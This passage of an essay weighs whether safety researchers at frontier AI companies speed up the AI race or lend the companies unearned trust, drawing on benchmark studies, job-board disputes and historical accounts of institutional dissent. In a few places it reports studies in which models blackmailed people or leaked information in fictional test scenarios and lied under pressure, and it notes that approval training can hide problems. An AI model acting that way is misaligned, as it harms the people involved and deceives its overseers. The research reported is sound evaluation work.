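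Even a few days' speedup can take a lot of working time from safety research. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety that year. If powerful AI arrives three days sooner, a field of that size loses 3,300 days of work, or about nine years of one person's time. If it arrives four weeks sooner, the field loses about 84 years. To make up for the loss, the research that caused the speedup must be worth at least as much to the field as the lost work. Governments and the public also lose those days or weeks.

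Christiano would say that some of these days matter more than others, because he expects people to do most of the useful safety work when AI systems are close to being dangerous. He thinks holding AI back early would let progress go faster later, when time is most valuable. A commenter asked whether it would be better to use the delay to agree not to rush forward. Christiano's argument depends on nobody doing that, so people who think capability restraint is achievable have less reason to accept it.

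Both sides can cite later events. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and could not recall a consumer internet product that had grown faster. The critic then raised the estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50%. Training on human preferences became a normal step in building commercial chatbots.

It also became a starting point for further safety research, as Christiano had hoped. *Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI*, by a researcher at Anthropic, describes it as a baseline for more robust methods. One of these is constitutional AI, in which a model learns from written principles. Since 2024, companies have also used reinforcement learning heavily on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the answer. The resulting gains depend much less on human preferences, but they come from the same general approach of rewarding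 a language model for good answers.

### Do better-behaved models hide the danger?

Nielsen wrote that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, newspapers would still be giving AI only minor mentions on their inside pages. Tay was a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist messages in 2016 after users taught it to. His example supports the idea that good behaviour attracts investment, but weakens the idea that bad behaviour would have alarmed the public. People ignore a product that behaves too badly to sell, and they notice a model's faults only once it works well enough to use every day. Christiano thought it might even have been good that ChatGPT got people to pay attention to AI slightly sooner.

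Microsoft's Bing chatbot is a better test, because it was both popular and badly behaved. When it insulted and threatened users in February 2023, Microsoft limited the length of conversations but kept the product running. Christiano's critic, relying on another writer's guess that Microsoft had not used human-feedback training, thought the company would now have to adopt it. Christiano had argued that leaving a fixable fault alone achieves little, since the company will fix it as soon as it causes trouble. A visible fault is more likely to lead to a halt if nobody knows how to fix it.

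Worse, training may remove the visible signs of a problem and leave the cause. Christiano accepted that a model trained on human approval may learn to do things that look fine but are bad. Researchers can sometimes expose such problems. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave commercial and open models fictional scenarios in which the models could blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral-Large, from the French company Mistral, did so in 85 percent of its decisions, and OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1 percent.

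Safety staff can therefore reduce or increase the evidence of danger that outsiders see. If they train a model to stop blackmailing people in tests and publish nothing, outsiders lose some of that evidence, but if they publish the test first, outsiders learn something that ordinary use of the product might never have shown them. A researcher who worries about hiding such evidence has a strong reason to ask, before taking a job, what the company will let them publish.

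### Safety scores that rise with capability

Some work labelled as safety may be capabilities work. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing* by measuring how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow general ability. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to reduce 26 chat models' results on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning to a single capability score for each model. This score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation between models.

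They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark. They called any correlation below 40 percent low. For comparison, they noted that scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5 percent.

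| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Recognizing what is ethical | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Supervising AI on questions too hard for most people | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench | −31.4% |
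| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. A company could raise its scores on them just by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They say it happens because companies want to look responsible, researchers want grants, and people tend to assume that a paper is about safety if a safety team or a famous safety researcher wrote it. As an example of how safety work gets confused with capability work, they say that "scalable oversight", originally the problem of supervising AI systems smarter than their supervisors, increasingly refers to ways of making models better at mathematics.

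Ren and colleagues found that more capable models score higher on certain safety tests. To show that safety researchers speed up the race, critics would need evidence that people who work on those tests make models more capable, which the study does not provide. Its results cast more doubt on the claimed benefits of the work. If a larger model will avoid common misconceptions anyway, a researcher who spends two years on that problem has prevented little harm. Ren and colleagues therefore advise safety researchers to work on problems that will persist or get worse as models grow.

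The models in that study are now old, and newer benchmarks try harder to separate what a model can do from what it tends to do. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguished lying from being mistaken. It found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and that many leading models lied under pressure. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how inclined models are toward harmful actions, such as cyberattacks, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and safety. It used the LMArena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes, to measure general ability, whereas *Safetywashing* had used the same leaderboard as a benchmark for alignment.

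Wang and colleagues compared models released in 2024 and 2025 on two tests of knowledge. Models that scored higher completed more tasks in simulated customer service (a correlation of +0.60 across 20 models). They were also somewhat more likely to blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe behaviour across 21 models). The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers included 40 models, though chance could explain the change. Models with similar knowledge scores also differed in how safely they behaved, depending on which company had made them.

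These results suggest that a model's safety depends partly on something companies do differently, and not only on its capability. Safety staff may therefore matter, although the cause of the differences could not be determined from the study. The results also do not rule out that safety work helps the companies commercially, because a precaution can make a model easier to sell without making it more capable.

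### Which safety work helps the product?

Training a model to follow instructions and give answers people like helps sales most directly, because that is what customers are paying for. The negative correlation in *Safetywashing* suggests that defences against jailbreaks add nothing to a model's ability, but a bank may refuse to put a chatbot on its website without them. Research into whether a model has hidden goals has had less obvious commercial use, but it could become valuable once companies want to leave AI systems unsupervised for long periods.

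Monitoring AI systems used inside the company can also speed up the race. Shlegeris's ten people would do this to catch a misbehaving system, but a company with good monitoring may feel able to hand more of its research to AI. Monitoring improves safety without speeding up the race if the company would have done that anyway, but it gives a company that was holding back out of caution a reason to go ahead.

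A bad result on a test for dangerous abilities can delay a model's release. But a company may promise not to release a dangerous model until its safeguards are ready, and how soon it can earn money from the model then depends on its safety staff. Nick Joseph, who led training at Anthropic, said in 2024 that he liked this about the company's policy because it put safety teams under the same pressure as product teams. He said that about once a week someone on a safety team asked him when models would reach the next danger level.

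If a company has promised to delay a model until its safety work is done, a safety team that finishes early brings the release forward. But without that policy, the company might not have waited at all. The team speeds up the race only if, without them, the company would have kept its promise and delayed the model for longer.

Safety staff are also only a few of the people who turn a model into revenue, so critics who blame alignment research for all of a company's growth are ignoring most of the people who produce it. The research group Epoch AI found that the share of Anthropic's job openings in sales and related work rose from 17 to 31 percent in a year, and OpenAI's from 18 to 28 percent. Much of the increase was in technical jobs helping customers use AI. These openings suggest that companies need more than a well-behaved model to win customers.

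### Where do safety researchers work?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people worked in technical safety research and 500 in other safety work, such as policy and advocacy, up from its author's 2022 estimates of 300 and 100. Anthropic had 40 of the technical researchers, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5, together 15 percent of the technical total. The author guessed these numbers from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. Some readers thought the companies' numbers were too low, and one said DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people.

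In March 2026, Olson counted far more safety staff at the companies, about 373 across four of them, including around 200 at OpenAI and two or three at Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI is unlikely to have grown from 15 safety staff to 200 in a few months, so most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of safety staff. If we add her 373 to the 514 technical researchers whom the 2025 analysis found elsewhere, the companies employ about 42 percent of the total. That is probably too high, because it combines a generous count of company staff with a strict count of everyone else. The true share could reasonably be anywhere between 15 and 42 percent.

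Olson counted safety staff as 3.4 percent of the more than 11,000 employees at the four companies. This supports Christiano's point that safety researchers are too few to account for much AI progress, unless a handful of them discover something as useful as human-feedback training. The share may also be falling. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* found that technical safety staff had grown by about 21 percent a year, while one reader estimated that capabilities staff were growing by 30 to 40 percent.

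Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence. After leaving OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that people there who focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as humans in all areas) were "being increasingly marginalized".

Safety staff may speed up the race more by attracting other people to the company than through their own work. Lazzaro (2024) suggested in Fortune that growing distrust of OpenAI might be helping Anthropic attract AI researchers. Nolan (2025) called the contest for talent one-sided in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*. Many of these recruits presumably made models more capable, but nobody seems to have counted how many came because of Anthropic's reputation for safety.

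An engineer who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic does not increase the number of people building powerful AI. But the move strengthens Anthropic and weakens OpenAI, which could make the race closer and more intense. Recruitment does more harm when a company's reputation for safety attracts someone who would otherwise have stayed out of the industry. It also does harm when people hired for safety switch to capabilities work or leave to found a competitor, as Dario Amodei did with Anthropic.

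### What outside groups lose

Concentrating researchers at the companies leaves fewer people to check what the companies say. The 2025 analysis estimated that the testing nonprofit METR had 31 technical staff, the British government's AI Security Institute had 50, and the American government's equivalent had only 10. These figures are also rough guesses, but they suggest that one company may employ more safety staff than its home country's government has to examine all the companies.

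Carlsmith worries that gathering so much of the safety field at Anthropic encourages people to think alike and makes them less willing to criticize the company. This concentration also means that if Anthropic's plan is wrong, many of the people best able to notice will be working on it.

The shortage is partly a lack of experienced researchers. By one estimate, research fellowships in AI safety will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the number of people the whole field employed a year earlier. Governments and nonprofits could fill junior posts from that group. They will find it harder to replace people who have trained a frontier model, since hardly anyone outside the companies has done it. Outside groups therefore lose more when an experienced researcher joins a company than when a new graduate does.

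Company researchers often mentor outsiders and write papers with them. This is why, in one count of safety papers, Google DeepMind researchers appeared on 107, although the company was the main institution behind only 42. Such collaboration helps outsiders do research, but it does not give a government its own staff to question a company's safety report.

### Research that needs a frontier model

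Defenders reply that some safety research is possible only inside the companies. *Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI* reports that Anthropic found many alignment techniques that work only on large models. A university group that tries such a technique on a small model may wrongly conclude that it fails. Researchers studying how dangerous behaviour develops during training also need access to the model at each stage, which companies rarely give outsiders.

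Another kind of safety work requires access to the whole product. For example, a team trying to make a model refuse more harmful requests without making it worse at coding or following instructions has to test the change on the real system. This work is also among the most helpful to sales, so the researchers with the best reason to work inside a company may also be the most likely to be accused of speeding up the race.

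Outsiders can do a good deal without such access. Wang and colleagues, five independent researchers, ran their tests through paid services that any customer can use. Joseph said that anyone could invent new tests for dangerous abilities, though people inside would be better at drawing those abilities out of a model because they could train it. Outsiders can also retrain models that companies such as Meta and DeepSeek have released for download. They cannot study a model that a company uses only internally, which may be its most dangerous.

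The argument from access therefore supports some safety jobs much better than others. It is strong for someone who studies how the largest models come to deceive people, but weak for someone who writes tests that would run just as well from outside. The argument would also weaken if companies let more outsiders examine unreleased models and training records, or if governments required them to, because fewer researchers would then have to join a company to do this work.

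## Do safety researchers lend their companies trust they have not earned?

When researchers who fear AI join a company for access to its models, outsiders may take that as an endorsement and a reason to trust the company.

The best evidence that anyone acts on the signal concerns recruits. Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 to do much the same job. Lazzaro took his move as a sign that a reputation for safety might matter in the competition for talent, where some pay packages reportedly reached $10 million. The evidence about legislators is anecdotal. One advocate of a global halt says several elected officials have noticed that the companies talk about risk but don't ask governments to stop everyone, including the companies themselves.

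Carlsmith mentions some evidence that early investors in Anthropic thought it had committed to not pushing the frontier of AI. He finds it plausible that this impression gave the company credibility. But investors seem to have got the impression from what the company told them, so it does not show that they care who works there. The general public probably pays the least attention to a company's staff, since few people could name an alignment researcher.

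How much anyone should infer about a company from its safety team depends on how often careless companies have one too. Suppose, using invented figures, that an outsider thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a company is careful, and that 95 percent of careful companies employ a respected safety team. The outsider then learns that the company has one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives the following results.

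| Share of careless companies with a respected safety team | Chance that this company is careful |
|---|---|
| 20% | 67% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 31% |

An outsider who assumes that worried experts avoid careless companies will start out 31 percent confident in a company and more than double that on learning it has a safety team. But Shlegeris wants every major developer to have some safety staff, and Halberstadt urges worried people to take alignment jobs even if the field as a whole does harm. The more people follow such advice, the less anyone can learn about a company from its safety team, and the closer the outsider's confidence should stay to 31 percent. Outsiders who don't know about this advice will trust the company too much, even if no researcher has told them anything false.

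### Looking safe and being safe

One critic's whole case against safety jobs at AI companies is that safety staff achieve little real safety but make their employers look responsible. An AI company needs staff, customers, investors and the tolerance of regulators, and would lose them if people thought its product too dangerous. Engineers in established industries make machines safe by designing them for particular uses, but the critic believes nobody can make general-purpose AI safe while companies scale it up at the current pace. The critic thinks that only restricting the companies would work, and that making them look responsible weakens public support for doing so.

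A sceptical reader replied that the critic's view implies the world would be better off if AI companies spent less on safety, and wanted much stronger arguments before accepting that. Like Karnofsky, the reader thought imperfect precautions might hold for long enough. The reader also suggested that staff who monitor a model's dangerous abilities might make the company look less safe, but the critic answered that having a whole team for this is good marketing.

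The reader also doubted that outsiders can tell a good safety team from a bad one. If they can't, a slightly better team makes the company safer without making it look safer. The critic conceded that this was a fair argument. If it is right, an unknown researcher who joins a large safety team adds almost no undeserved trust. Famous researchers add more, as do the first few safety researchers at a company. Shlegeris thinks those first few can also do the most good.

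AI companies might still appear committed to safety if worried researchers stayed away. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind pointed out that many people who adjust models after their main training, for instance to stop them flattering users, don't think much about catastrophic risk. If every worried researcher resigned, a company could still present these people to policymakers as its alignment staff.

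### The 80,000 Hours job board

When 80,000 Hours lists a job at an AI company, readers may conclude that people who care about doing good approve of the employer. The same critic complained to the organization about this in 2023. On its job board, 80,000 Hours called the jobs "handpicked", described Anthropic as "an AI safety and research company" and gave no warning about the companies' conduct. Some of the jobs, such as IT support at OpenAI and product management at Anthropic, had no obvious connection with safety. The critic feared that the companies would use their alignment work to fend off stricter rules and attract idealistic engineers.

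80,000 Hours removed one engineering job. The critic made the complaint public about nine months later. The organization replied that it did not think safety research at the companies was harmful on balance. It also thought that even a job outside safety could be the best next step for some readers.

The dispute resumed in July 2024, soon after the public learned how OpenAI had kept departing staff from criticizing it. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Raemon (2024) accused the company of being manipulative and reckless and neglecting the most important safety work. Raemon thought the case against listing Anthropic's jobs was less clear.

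Conor Barnes, who manages the board, replied that a listing does not endorse the employer. 80,000 Hours had already cut its OpenAI listings to direct safety work and information security. Barnes defended the security listings, arguing that even a reckless company should keep its models from leaking to competitors. Barnes did not expect OpenAI's descriptions of its safety teams to be outright lies, but would count it as evidence against listing a team's jobs if the team published no relevant safety research within about a year.

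One critic in the discussion thought this too trusting, given that OpenAI had already broken its promise to provide computing power for safety research. The critic read an OpenAI advertisement for an alignment researcher and guessed, with 60 percent confidence, that the job was really capabilities work. Another commenter thought that no disclaimer could cancel the endorsement implied by listing a job, because readers who saw a warning beside it would assume it must be exceptionally valuable to have made the list anyway. The commenter added that anyone able to do important work at OpenAI would already know the company was hiring, so a listing would mostly affect people who were undecided.

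A third commenter proposed separating the employers that 80,000 Hours endorses from the rest. The commenter would think better of the existing job board if a survey found that fewer than 10 percent of visitors took a listing as an endorsement. Nobody in the discussion had such a survey, so both sides were guessing what visitors inferred.

The board has since changed in ways that meet part of the complaint. In November 2026, 80,000 Hours labelled the listings for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI "AI safety, policy & security roles only". It described all three in the same words, as frontier AI research and product companies with teams working on alignment, policy and security. These companies still take up a lot of the board, with 39 jobs at Anthropic and 28 each at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, compared with 17 at the research group FAR AI, 11 at Apollo Research, which audits AI systems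 for deception, and 5 at Redwood. In *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), 80,000 Hours also announced that it would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change.

80,000 Hours is more cautious in its written advice, which recommends avoiding most jobs at frontier AI companies, including sales, communications and capabilities research, unless the reader feels "awesome" about the company's leadership as a force for good. It also warns readers not to rely on what employees say because, although most are honest, companies select people who believe in their decisions. Costly actions, such as large expenditures, are better evidence. A recruit who follows this advice will not be easily misled by the endorsement signal. The critic had asked how many people read the advice before clicking through to apply, and without that number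 it is hard to know how much the advice protects recruits.

80,000 Hours also has ties to Anthropic, one of the companies it lists. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, the foundation Karnofsky cofounded, and Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president. 80,000 Hours discloses both the funding and the marriage. These ties do not show that it lists jobs for the wrong reasons, but readers who take the job board for an independent opinion should know about them. Connor Williams (2026) makes a broader charge in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, arguing that the whole movement has grown too close to AI companies.

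### Asking insiders to speak against the race

In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau (2025) proposed a way for people to work at an AI company without making the race look acceptable. They asked safety researchers who would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence to the present race to say so publicly, in words that outsiders understand. They asked those with influence at a company to get it to promise not to retaliate, and to tell the public if it refuses. They also asked other people worried about AI to praise those who join a company and speak out, and to be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who join and keep quiet.

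Bagiński and Buteau treat the race as a stag hunt, a standard problem in game theory. Hunters who work together can catch a stag, but one who waits for it alone goes hungry, so anyone who doubts the others will chase a rabbit. Unlike a player in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunter prefers to cooperate as long as the others will, so it helps if everyone knows what the others want. A researcher can keep working for a racing company while saying that they would rather all the companies stopped. Bagiński and Buteau compare this to the United States, which was prepared to build more nuclear warheads while signalling that it wanted a coordinated reduction.

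Carlsmith believes that some companies would race whatever the others did. If so, the comparison with a stag hunt doesn't apply to them, though statements by insiders might still help persuade governments to stop those companies.

Bagiński and Buteau also value speaking out because it is personally risky. A researcher who says nothing may have joined the company to reduce the risk from AI, or may want an interesting job with a good salary, and outsiders can't tell which. Someone who risks their standing with colleagues by supporting a ban gives better evidence of their motives.

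Several company employees answered in the comments. An OpenAI researcher repeated that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe seemed really bad, and wished people could coordinate to avoid it. An Anthropic employee who works on capabilities was only about 70 percent confident that a global moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement. Another employee opposed a ban but thought OpenAI should let its staff speak freely about one.

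The DeepMind safety researcher doubted that the proposal would achieve much. The researcher thought a ban was politically unrealistic and would have been shocked if more than 50 company employees, out of thousands, had called for one. Well-known scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton were already warning publicly about AI, so the researcher expected a few dozen less famous names to add little. Even if half of all company safety staff made stronger statements than their employers did, policymakers would still hear experts disagreeing. Senior managers might also come to see safety researchers as troublemakers and stop listening to them.

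The advocate who had spoken to elected officials replied that 12 respected people at one company could be enough to change what their colleagues felt able to say, and that company leaders might eventually follow. The DeepMind researcher liked that goal better, but thought people should pursue it with internal memos. The advocate agreed that speaking up inside the company was probably better for people with no public profile, but still wanted researchers who gave interviews to mention that they thought the race was crazy. Otherwise, listeners would conclude that the scientists had things under control.

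Another commenter warned that if the community expected such statements, peer pressure would push people into making extreme ones. Outsiders would then learn less from them, since some people would sign only to avoid disapproval.

Later events made it look easier to gather many signatures. By September 2026, more than 1,300 people had signed the employees' petition for pacing AI development, as Nolan reported. That month some of the companies' chief executives called for a slowdown, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks. But people can sign such a petition without wanting a ban, so the signatures do not show that the DeepMind researcher guessed wrong.

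### Carlsmith's disclaimer

Two months after Bagiński and Buteau's post, Carlsmith published an unusually detailed account of what he was endorsing by joining Anthropic. He prefers the company to some of its competitors but does not endorse all its past behaviour or stated views. He thinks it was bad that Anthropic once had secret non-disparagement agreements, which it has since dropped. He believes he is substantially more worried about misalignment than its staff and leaders typically are, and he might push harder for regulation than the company does. He does not feel obliged to defend Anthropic, or to speak up whenever he disagrees with it.

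The most damaging part of Carlsmith's statement is his view that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, which is the company's central task. The best plan he knows is to get lucky or to have AI systems solve the problem in a hurry, though people will have little experience with those systems and may be unable to check their work. He wants Anthropic to be ready to support efforts to stop everyone from building superintelligence. He can also imagine a time when the company should leave the race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

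People who read all this have little excuse for treating Carlsmith's job as proof that Anthropic is safe, but his post drew only about 50 likes and a handful of comments on his own site. A careful recruit may well find it, because he also posted it on a forum for effective altruists and 80,000 Hours links to it from its advice on working at AI companies. A legislator or investor who hears only that Anthropic hired a philosopher known for worrying about AI probably won't find it.

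Candour can also create trust. One forum reader wrote that Carlsmith seemed exceptionally thoughtful and earnest, and that this made them feel good about his move. A company also looks unusually open to criticism when it hires someone who says the company might help destroy humanity. Such a hire is some evidence of how the company treats dissent, but it does not make the company's models any safer.

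### Hubinger agrees with a colleague who quit

Ten months later, Coxon's resignation post reached a much larger audience, with more than 115 million views within days, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Hubinger publicly replied that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of the risk. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Marks, speaking only for himself, added that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that can "nudge" them toward better behaviour.

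Hubinger was still in charge of alignment science at Anthropic. Outsiders who had assumed that the company must have the problem under control because it employed him now knew that he disagreed. The Next Web stressed that this assessment came from the person responsible for the work. That makes it harder to dismiss as an unhappy employee's complaint than a resignation letter would be. He also spoke at a time when doing so could cost his employer money. Nolan reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, perhaps as early as the following month, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

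His statement shows that a safety researcher can weaken the endorsement signal without leaving the company. Some of the signal remained, because he also wrote that he believed Anthropic "is trying its best". Readers could reasonably have become less confident in the company's plans but more confident in its intentions, and some may have decided that such an honest company ought to lead the race.

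Hubinger also reached much of his audience because of Coxon. Carlsmith had already written that no company had an adequate plan, but few people noticed. The subject became news only after a resignation, and the agreement of people still at Anthropic then made the story harder to dismiss. The 115 million views were of Coxon's post, and many who saw it may never have seen the replies.

### What staff may say

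Outsiders can learn something from employees' silence only if the employees were free to speak. Before Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he and the company agreed on terms for his public writing. He needs approval to publish anything specifically about his work there, but he can write freely about other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He keeps the communications staff informally updated about what he plans to write on AI. He still expects some social pressure, and would see it as a strong reason to leave if he couldn't write as he wants. Carlsmith is an established writer, and a junior engineer might not get the same terms.

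The DeepMind researcher described tighter limits in 2025. Staff could say a fair amount about the dangers of AI, but the company let them speak to journalists or appear on podcasts only if it trusted them to avoid remarks that would make damaging headlines. Companies' communications departments often demand the right to edit a podcast. An employee who called the race insane in an interview would probably lose permission to give more. The researcher thought the company might fire someone only for repeatedly defying instructions on prominent programmes, and was not sure it would even then. Posting something provocative on social media was much less serious than speaking to the media without permission.

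The researcher considered this normal for a large company and thought audiences should assume its representatives are not fully speaking their minds. But the researcher admitted that listeners to a recent podcast interview might have drawn some wrong conclusions from it. The advocate of a halt replied that a company that punished such remarks would be using its alignment researchers to make itself look good, and that resigning and saying why might then be the better choice.

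A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances, and the process influenced which projects people were willing to take on. Formal rules do not explain all the silence, though. A person who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind remembered being vaguely afraid to speak publicly, but in hindsight often could not name anything worth fearing.

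An outsider should therefore infer little from the silence of staff who need permission to speak, and somewhat more when staff have seen colleagues criticize the company and keep their jobs. Hubinger's example is only a partial guide even at Anthropic, because a company has more to lose by punishing a senior scientist than an unknown one. Researchers who cannot criticize their employer can at least follow Bagiński and Buteau's suggestion and tell the public about the restriction. This is easiest before they accept the job, when they can ask for their terms and publish them, as Carlsmith did.

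## Does the job change the judgment of people who joined to change the company?

Even an AI company employee who is free to object may decide to wait, because objecting now could use up influence they will need for something more important. The same reasoning applies at the next decision, so they may wait again. Critics also worry that the employee will gradually come to see less to object to.

### The effectiveness trap

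James Thomson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, described this kind of postponement in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). He wanted to explain why officials who doubted the Vietnam War did so little to stop it. He wrote that what officials in Washington valued most was their "effectiveness", a mysterious mix of training, style and connections. To protect it, they kept quiet in front of powerful men, or gave way on one issue so that they would have influence on later ones. Few resigned in protest, because by leaving they would have given up even a small chance of preventing something bad. Thomson called this the effectiveness trap. His argument is about how doubts lose their force inside institutions, and applying it to AI companies does not mean that their staff are as guilty as people who planned a war.

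The trap of always waiting to object is hard to escape because each decision to wait can be reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher can make one serious objection before her managers stop listening. Each year, her company's decisions become 20 percent more important, while her chance of changing one falls by 10 percent. Waiting a year then makes her objection worth 8 percent more (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08), and the same will be true next year, so she never objects. Waiting works only if she can recognize the last good moment before it passes, which is difficult when nobody knows when AI will become dangerous. The example assumes that objecting uses up influence, but a warning that proves correct may add to it.

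Speaking up did not always help either. When Undersecretary of State George Ball began to express doubts about the war, his colleagues made him the official devil's advocate and periodically asked him to argue against escalation. Ball presumably felt he had fought for what was right, the others felt they had given him a fair hearing, and the escalation continued. Thomson called this the domestication of dissenters, and admitted that he had enjoyed being his own boss's "favorite dove".

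The White House also used doubters for public relations, since they were good at calming other doubters. One of Thomson's colleagues spent three quarters of his working days on this. Thomson had to write a pamphlet, *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

The economist Albert Hirschman discussed Thomson's account in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how people respond when an organization gets worse, either by leaving (exit) or by complaining (voice). Hirschman argued that an official dissenter loses power because everyone knows what he will say and can discount it. The dissenter also gives up his strongest weapon, the threat to resign in protest, when he agrees to stay on the team.

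Hirschman saw that leaving can become harder as an organization becomes more harmful. Unlike a customer who stops buying bad bread, an official who resigns still lives with his country's foreign policy, so he may feel that he must stay to prevent the worst, and feel it more strongly as things deteriorate. A safety researcher who quits is likewise still exposed to whatever the company builds. If she stays because of the danger, reckless behaviour by the company gives her more reason to stay, and she may never find a reason to leave.

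Thomson conceded that the war might have escalated faster if Ball had kept silent or left sooner. Safety researchers can make the same argument about their own companies, and it is just as hard to check. Thomson thought American officials were reluctant to resign partly because they had no parliamentary back bench to retreat to. An experienced safety researcher, however, can often continue similar work at a nonprofit or a government institute.

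### Forgetting that the lesser evil is an evil

Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who had fled Nazi Germany, attacked a related defence in her 1964 essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*. People who had served the regime argued that anyone facing two evils has a duty to choose the lesser one, and that refusing to choose is irresponsible. Arendt replied that people who choose the lesser evil "forget very quickly that they chose evil". She thought totalitarian governments deliberately used the acceptance of lesser evils to get officials and the public used to accepting evil as such.

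Arendt's point is that people tend to forget that they are complicit. An AI company is not a totalitarian government, but people there can forget in the same way without anyone planning it. Suppose a researcher joins a company that she considers reckless but better than its rivals. Two years later, she may compare each decision with the previous one, or with what a rival just did, instead of with what she would have accepted when she joined. Lepora and Goodin say that a person can be complicit in a wrong and still be right to take part, but someone who relies on their view has to keep remembering that she is complicit.

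Arendt also wrote that many of her friends and other public figures changed their minds in 1933. She was more disturbed by those whose opinions had sincerely changed than by those who pretended to agree out of fear. She thought the first group were impressed by the Nazis' success and could not hold their own judgment against what they took to be the verdict of history. This is one extreme case, so we can't infer from it how often people change in ordinary jobs. But it shows why sincerity is a poor test of whether someone's judgment has shifted, since people who have changed in this way mean what they say.

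### What shares do to judgment

AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares or options that vest (become theirs to keep) gradually over several years, and employees who leave early lose the rest. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a public company worth $1 trillion, so a stake of one hundred-thousandth is worth $10 million.

Suppose a researcher receives shares worth $2 million that vest evenly over four years. If she leaves after one year, she gives up $1.5 million, or $6 million if the share price has quadrupled by then. Leaving therefore costs her more as the company does better in the race, which may be when she has the most reason to go. Some people still leave, as Coxon did when he resigned two months before his options would have vested, which Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity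 Vested*.

Shares that have already vested affect judgment differently. The researcher keeps them if she resigns, but she loses money if a release she delays or a law she supports lowers the share price. Carlsmith notes that outsiders who own AI stocks have a similar conflict, but that an employee with influence over safety decisions can affect the trade-off between safety and share value much more directly.

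Giving the shares away does not fully solve the problem. An employee who has pledged half of her shares to malaria charities has no selfish reason to want that half to rise in value, but she may believe that lives depend on it, and an altruist could find that harder to ignore than her own wealth.

### Colleagues and confidential information

People tend to absorb the views of those around them, and Carlsmith worried that Anthropic might be an echo chamber. He had heard that its staff were prone to groupthink and too confident that the company would put safety ahead of commercial incentives, and that its leaders were partly responsible. He found this hard to assess from outside and planned to judge the culture once he worked there. Working there would give him better evidence, but it would also expose him to the pressure to conform.

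Agreement between colleagues can be weaker evidence than it seems. In the summer of 1964, President Johnson asked his chief advisers for as wide a range of options on Vietnam as possible. According to Thomson, they converged on bombing the North and offered only two alternatives, which amounted to blowing up the world or running away. To the president, this looked like the unanimous judgment of everyone he trusted. Similarly, if ten researchers at an AI company have read the same internal memos and discussed them mostly with each other, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who reached the same view separately.

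Confidentiality makes this worse, because staff can discuss some of the most important questions only with colleagues. They can also dismiss a critic as someone who hasn't seen the evidence, and the critic has no way to reply. In a crisis, officials in Washington treated the briefing papers as too sensitive even for their own specialists to review, so the people who knew most about Vietnam could not correct them.

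But private information is also the best reason an insider could have for changing their mind. It helps to ask what the new opinion is about. Someone who joins a company learns a lot about its models and precautions but much less about its rivals, which keep their own secrets. If she becomes more confident in the company's monitoring after seeing it work, she has probably learned something, but if she becomes more suspicious of its rivals, she may only have picked up her colleagues' opinions.

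### The duty to stay ahead

Shaya Zarkesh thinks that suspicion of rivals shaped the judgment of people at Anthropic, including his own. He joined the company in October 2024 to research training AI to use computers, and later led a team that built internal research infrastructure. He quit in late summer 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. In November he published *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), which he updated on December 1.

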